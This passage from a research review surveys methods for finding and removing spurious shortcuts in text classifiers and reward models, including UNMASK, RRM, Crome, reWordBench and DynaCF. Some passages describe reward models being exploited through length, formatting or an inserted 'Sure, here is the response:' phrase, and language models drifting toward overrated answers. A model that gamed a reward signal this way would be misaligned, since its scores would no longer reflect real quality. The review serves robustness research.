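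Where an edit is made matters more than how many words it changes. For sexism, people changed 2.4 words on average, Flan-T5 changed 2.6 and ChatGPT changed 11.6. The human edits were far more useful than Flan-T5's, though they were about the same size.

Even correct edits can teach a classifier a new shortcut. Both people and ChatGPT often made a text non-sexist by deleting the gender words, as when "Women will make more progress by being patient" became "Individuals will make more progress by being patient". A classifier trained on such pairs may learn that any mention of women suggests sexism and flag harmless posts about women. Joshi and He found that training favours the features editors change, which here include gender words that don't make a text sexist by themselves.

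Sen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to label the test items directly. It often beat the trained classifiers, but it did poorly on a sexism dataset from 2023, which was too recent to have been in its training data. They therefore suspect its training data included some of the older test sets.

### Finding shortcuts with executable rules

Human editors must be paid and need to know what to change. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, instead uses a language model to propose the shortcuts. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, writing each as a line of Python code that is either true or false for any text. For example, one rule for natural language inference is true if more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also appear in the other.

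The rules are code, so testing them needs no further judgment from a language model. A program applies each rule to 5,000 training examples and keeps the rules that are associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. It measures association with the odds ratio. For instance, about 32% of second sentences in contradictions contain a negation such as "not" or "never", compared with about 14% in the other two classes. The odds are 0.32/0.68 and 0.14/0.86, so the ratio is about 2.9. For natural language inference, GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and the program kept ten after removing duplicates, faulty code and weak associations.

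Ravuru and Srivastava then test whether a trained classifier uses each rule. They first check whether the classifier still favours the associated label on examples where the rule is true but that label is wrong. If it does, GPT-4o edits examples so that the rule becomes false while the correct label stays the same. They count a rule as exploited if these edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

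BERT exploited nine of the ten inference rules and RoBERTa exploited six. The largest effects came from shared words, where the edits lowered the probability of "entailment" (that the second sentence follows from the first) by 11 to 15 points. The evidence that neither model used the rule with the highest odds ratio is weak because the test had only 27 edited pairs. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9-point drop for negation, which was detected with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the smaller test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

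Finally, the rules define groups for retraining. Each rule is either true or false for a given example, so with three labels it gives six groups. If all six are the same size, the rule no longer predicts the label. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the classifier's last layer on such balanced groups. A product of experts trains the classifier alongside a small model that uses only the rules, so that examples whose labels the rules already predict have less influence.

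On natural language inference, a weighted product of experts worked best. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to 64.99% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. HANS is built from sentence pairs that share many words. RoBERTa's accuracy on it rose 4.08 points to 78.56%. On SNLI, which was not designed to test reliance on shared words, BERT's accuracy stayed at about 80%. The method therefore seems to correct the shortcuts it targets without improving inference in general.

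### Insults, identities and sentiment words

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments with labels for toxicity and for eight identities, such as Muslim or female, that a comment may mention. Classifiers often learn to associate mentions of these identities with toxicity. The usual measure of this problem is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and toxicity label.

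UNMASK found ten rules in this data. Six of them contained words for six of the eight identities, although GPT-4o was never given the identity labels. Retraining the last layer with these rules raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and RoBERTa's from 55.66% to 72.12%. Earlier work with BERT had reached 70.1% using human-labelled groups. The 1.7-point difference is within the variation between training runs, so the rules appear to be about as good as the human labels. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

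The retraining method matters here too. With a product of experts, UNMASK's rules gave 65.96%, worse than the 69.34% from a simple list of words that often appear in toxic comments. For all eight identities, the rules made the classifier more accurate than the word list did on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones, so a filter like this would wrongly delete fewer comments but let more abuse through.

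One of the ten rules, which matches words such as "idiot" and "stupid", is also questionable as a shortcut, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. Removing these words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of any rule. The edits should have left the comments toxic in some other way. A human reviewer agreed that 49 of 50 CivilComments edits had kept their label, but only five of those 50 tested this rule.

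For film reviews, the rules looked for sentiment words, and the editing test had found no rule that BERT exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava still retrained BERT on eight of these rules. With last-layer retraining, accuracy on IMDB film reviews changed from 92.07% to 91.85%. It rose by about one point on another set of film reviews, but fell from 91.41% to 90.66% on Yelp and from 78.95% to 75.28% on tweets. Finding and removing a correlation is therefore not enough, and can lower accuracy if the classifier never relied on it.

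The same caution applies to Ravuru and Srivastava's case study of RewardBench2, a test set for reward models. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. In other sections, length, markdown headings or a teacher-like opening correlated with the label. A reward model could therefore get some items right from surface features, but the study doesn't show that any model does, because they ran only the discovery and statistical steps and didn't test or retrain a reward model. A refusal may also be the right response to a dangerous request, in which case the correlation is legitimate.

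### Training reward models on changed answers

RRM (robust reward model) pairs existing answers with different prompts without changing the text. On a prompt about photosynthesis, the answer written for it should beat an answer written for a prompt about taxes. Two answers that both come from other prompts should tie. Long or heavily formatted answers often lose or tie in these new pairs, so length and formatting predict the label less well. Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or unsure, for a total of 2.4 million.

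Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. The loss is understandable, because a model can reject an answer to a different prompt as off topic without detecting a wrong date or a faulty calculation.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) adds edits of that kind. Its method, Crome, uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities that should decide the score, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that one of these qualities gets better or worse. For the label-preserving part, Crome places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so differences in length and style should not favour either one.

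With Δ as the difference between two scores, the loss is

L = −Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a better answer, and the second covers ties. A tie contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2, with λ set to 1. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign before the second sum, which would push tied answers apart. The text makes clear that the aim is to bring them together.)

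Built on the language model Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 87.84% on RewardBench, against 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for ordinary training on the same original data. Most of the lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning, where the edits can change the content that matters. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lead shrank to 1.1 points. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version on the quality edits without ties, and every version with label-preserving pairs did better. This fits the finding in aspect-based sentiment analysis that training data should include more than one class of edit.

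### Accuracy on transformed inputs

RewardBench also contains shortcuts. In its mathematics items, the correct answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always follows a "# Answer" heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats, and one reward model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. Their test applies 28 such transformations, including paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant additions. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy.

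To make reward models more stable, they had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the training answers and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the human score and y′ is the paraphrase. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without the penalty:

| Section | Original, standard | Original, with penalty | Transformed, standard | Transformed, with penalty |
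|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy lost when difficult chat questions were transformed fell by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original questions. On safety, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and transformed items, so the smaller gap between them is not a benefit.

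In the other three sections, accuracy on transformed items rose by three to four points. The training data contained only paraphrases, and most of the transformations are quite different from these, so the gain is better evidence of general robustness than a gain on familiar edits would be. In all four sections, the penalty also worked better than just adding the paraphrases to the training data. Comparing the two versions directly had a similar advantage when aspects were added to reviews.

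Srivastava and colleagues re-created 23 of the transformations. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, Crome scored 67.90% on transformed items, compared with 64.68% for RRM and 59.97% for ordinary training. Crome led RRM by 3.2 points on these items and 2.6 points on the originals, so most of its lead reflects better general judgment rather than special resistance to transformations.

### Newer methods that use edits as probes

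*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses label-preserving edits to weight each training pair. A program removes formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the preferred answer and compares the current model's scores before and after. If the edit cuts the preferred answer's lead from 1.2 points to 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If the edit reverses the preference, the pair gets a further penalty, but no weight falls below 0.1.

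The gains were largest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the smaller model improved from below chance to chance. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits were supposed to reveal.

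*HARVE* (2026) describes a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model of this kind computes its score as w·h, where h is its internal representation of the answer and w is a fixed vector. From pairs of good answers and answers that exploit a weakness, the method estimates directions in which the two differ. For a single direction u of length 1, the corrected vector is

w′ = w − (w·u) u

Moving h along u then no longer changes the score. The paper introduces a test with 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, and reports severe failures on some of them across eight reward models. The correction improved robustness more than fine-tuning did. It could remove useful information if real quality also differs along u, although the paper reports that the correction preserved general performance.

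*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its reward model's average score hardly varies with the length of mathematical answers. But the longer and shorter answers are not versions of the same answer, so they may also differ in quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests the effect of length more directly by comparing the scores of longer and shorter rewrites with the same content.

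### Effects on the language model's answers

A more robust reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. The simplest test is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A stricter test trains the language model on the reward model's choices. Liu and colleagues did both with RRM, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The table shows how often the answers beat those of GPT-4, in percent, before and after a statistical correction for length:

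| Reward model | Use | Uncorrected | Corrected for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 57.62 | 40.52 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 63.03 | 62.82 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 41.07 | 33.46 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 37.13 | 48.29 | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 43.31 | 52.49 | 1,723 |

RRM's 19-point gain after DPO is mostly due to length, since the gain without length correction is only two points. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality and targets no other shortcut, achieved 15 of the 19 points. Shorter answers of similar quality are still better for readers.

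Another experiment shows more directly that RRM can remove a shortcut that nobody identified in advance. Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the same phrase to randomly chosen answers from a language model. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty also improved the final answers, both in best-of-64 selection and after fine-tuning on the selected answers. Llama-3-70B, used as the judge, preferred them to answers obtained with a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. It had also written the paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned some of Llama's preferences. For Crome, Srivastava and colleagues report only best-of-N results. When the reward models chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.79%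 of the time and the ordinary model's 21.88%, with ties in the rest. Crome's choices also complied with fewer harmful requests, without refusing noticeably more harmless ones.

These tests are a limited test of the reward model's robustness. In the DPO experiment, the original language model wrote five answers per prompt, and training used only the best and worst. Reinforcement learning can be a harder test, because the language model keeps producing new answers as it trains and can shift towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds adversarial answers to the reward model's training data and reports better results when the retrained reward model guides reinforcement learning.
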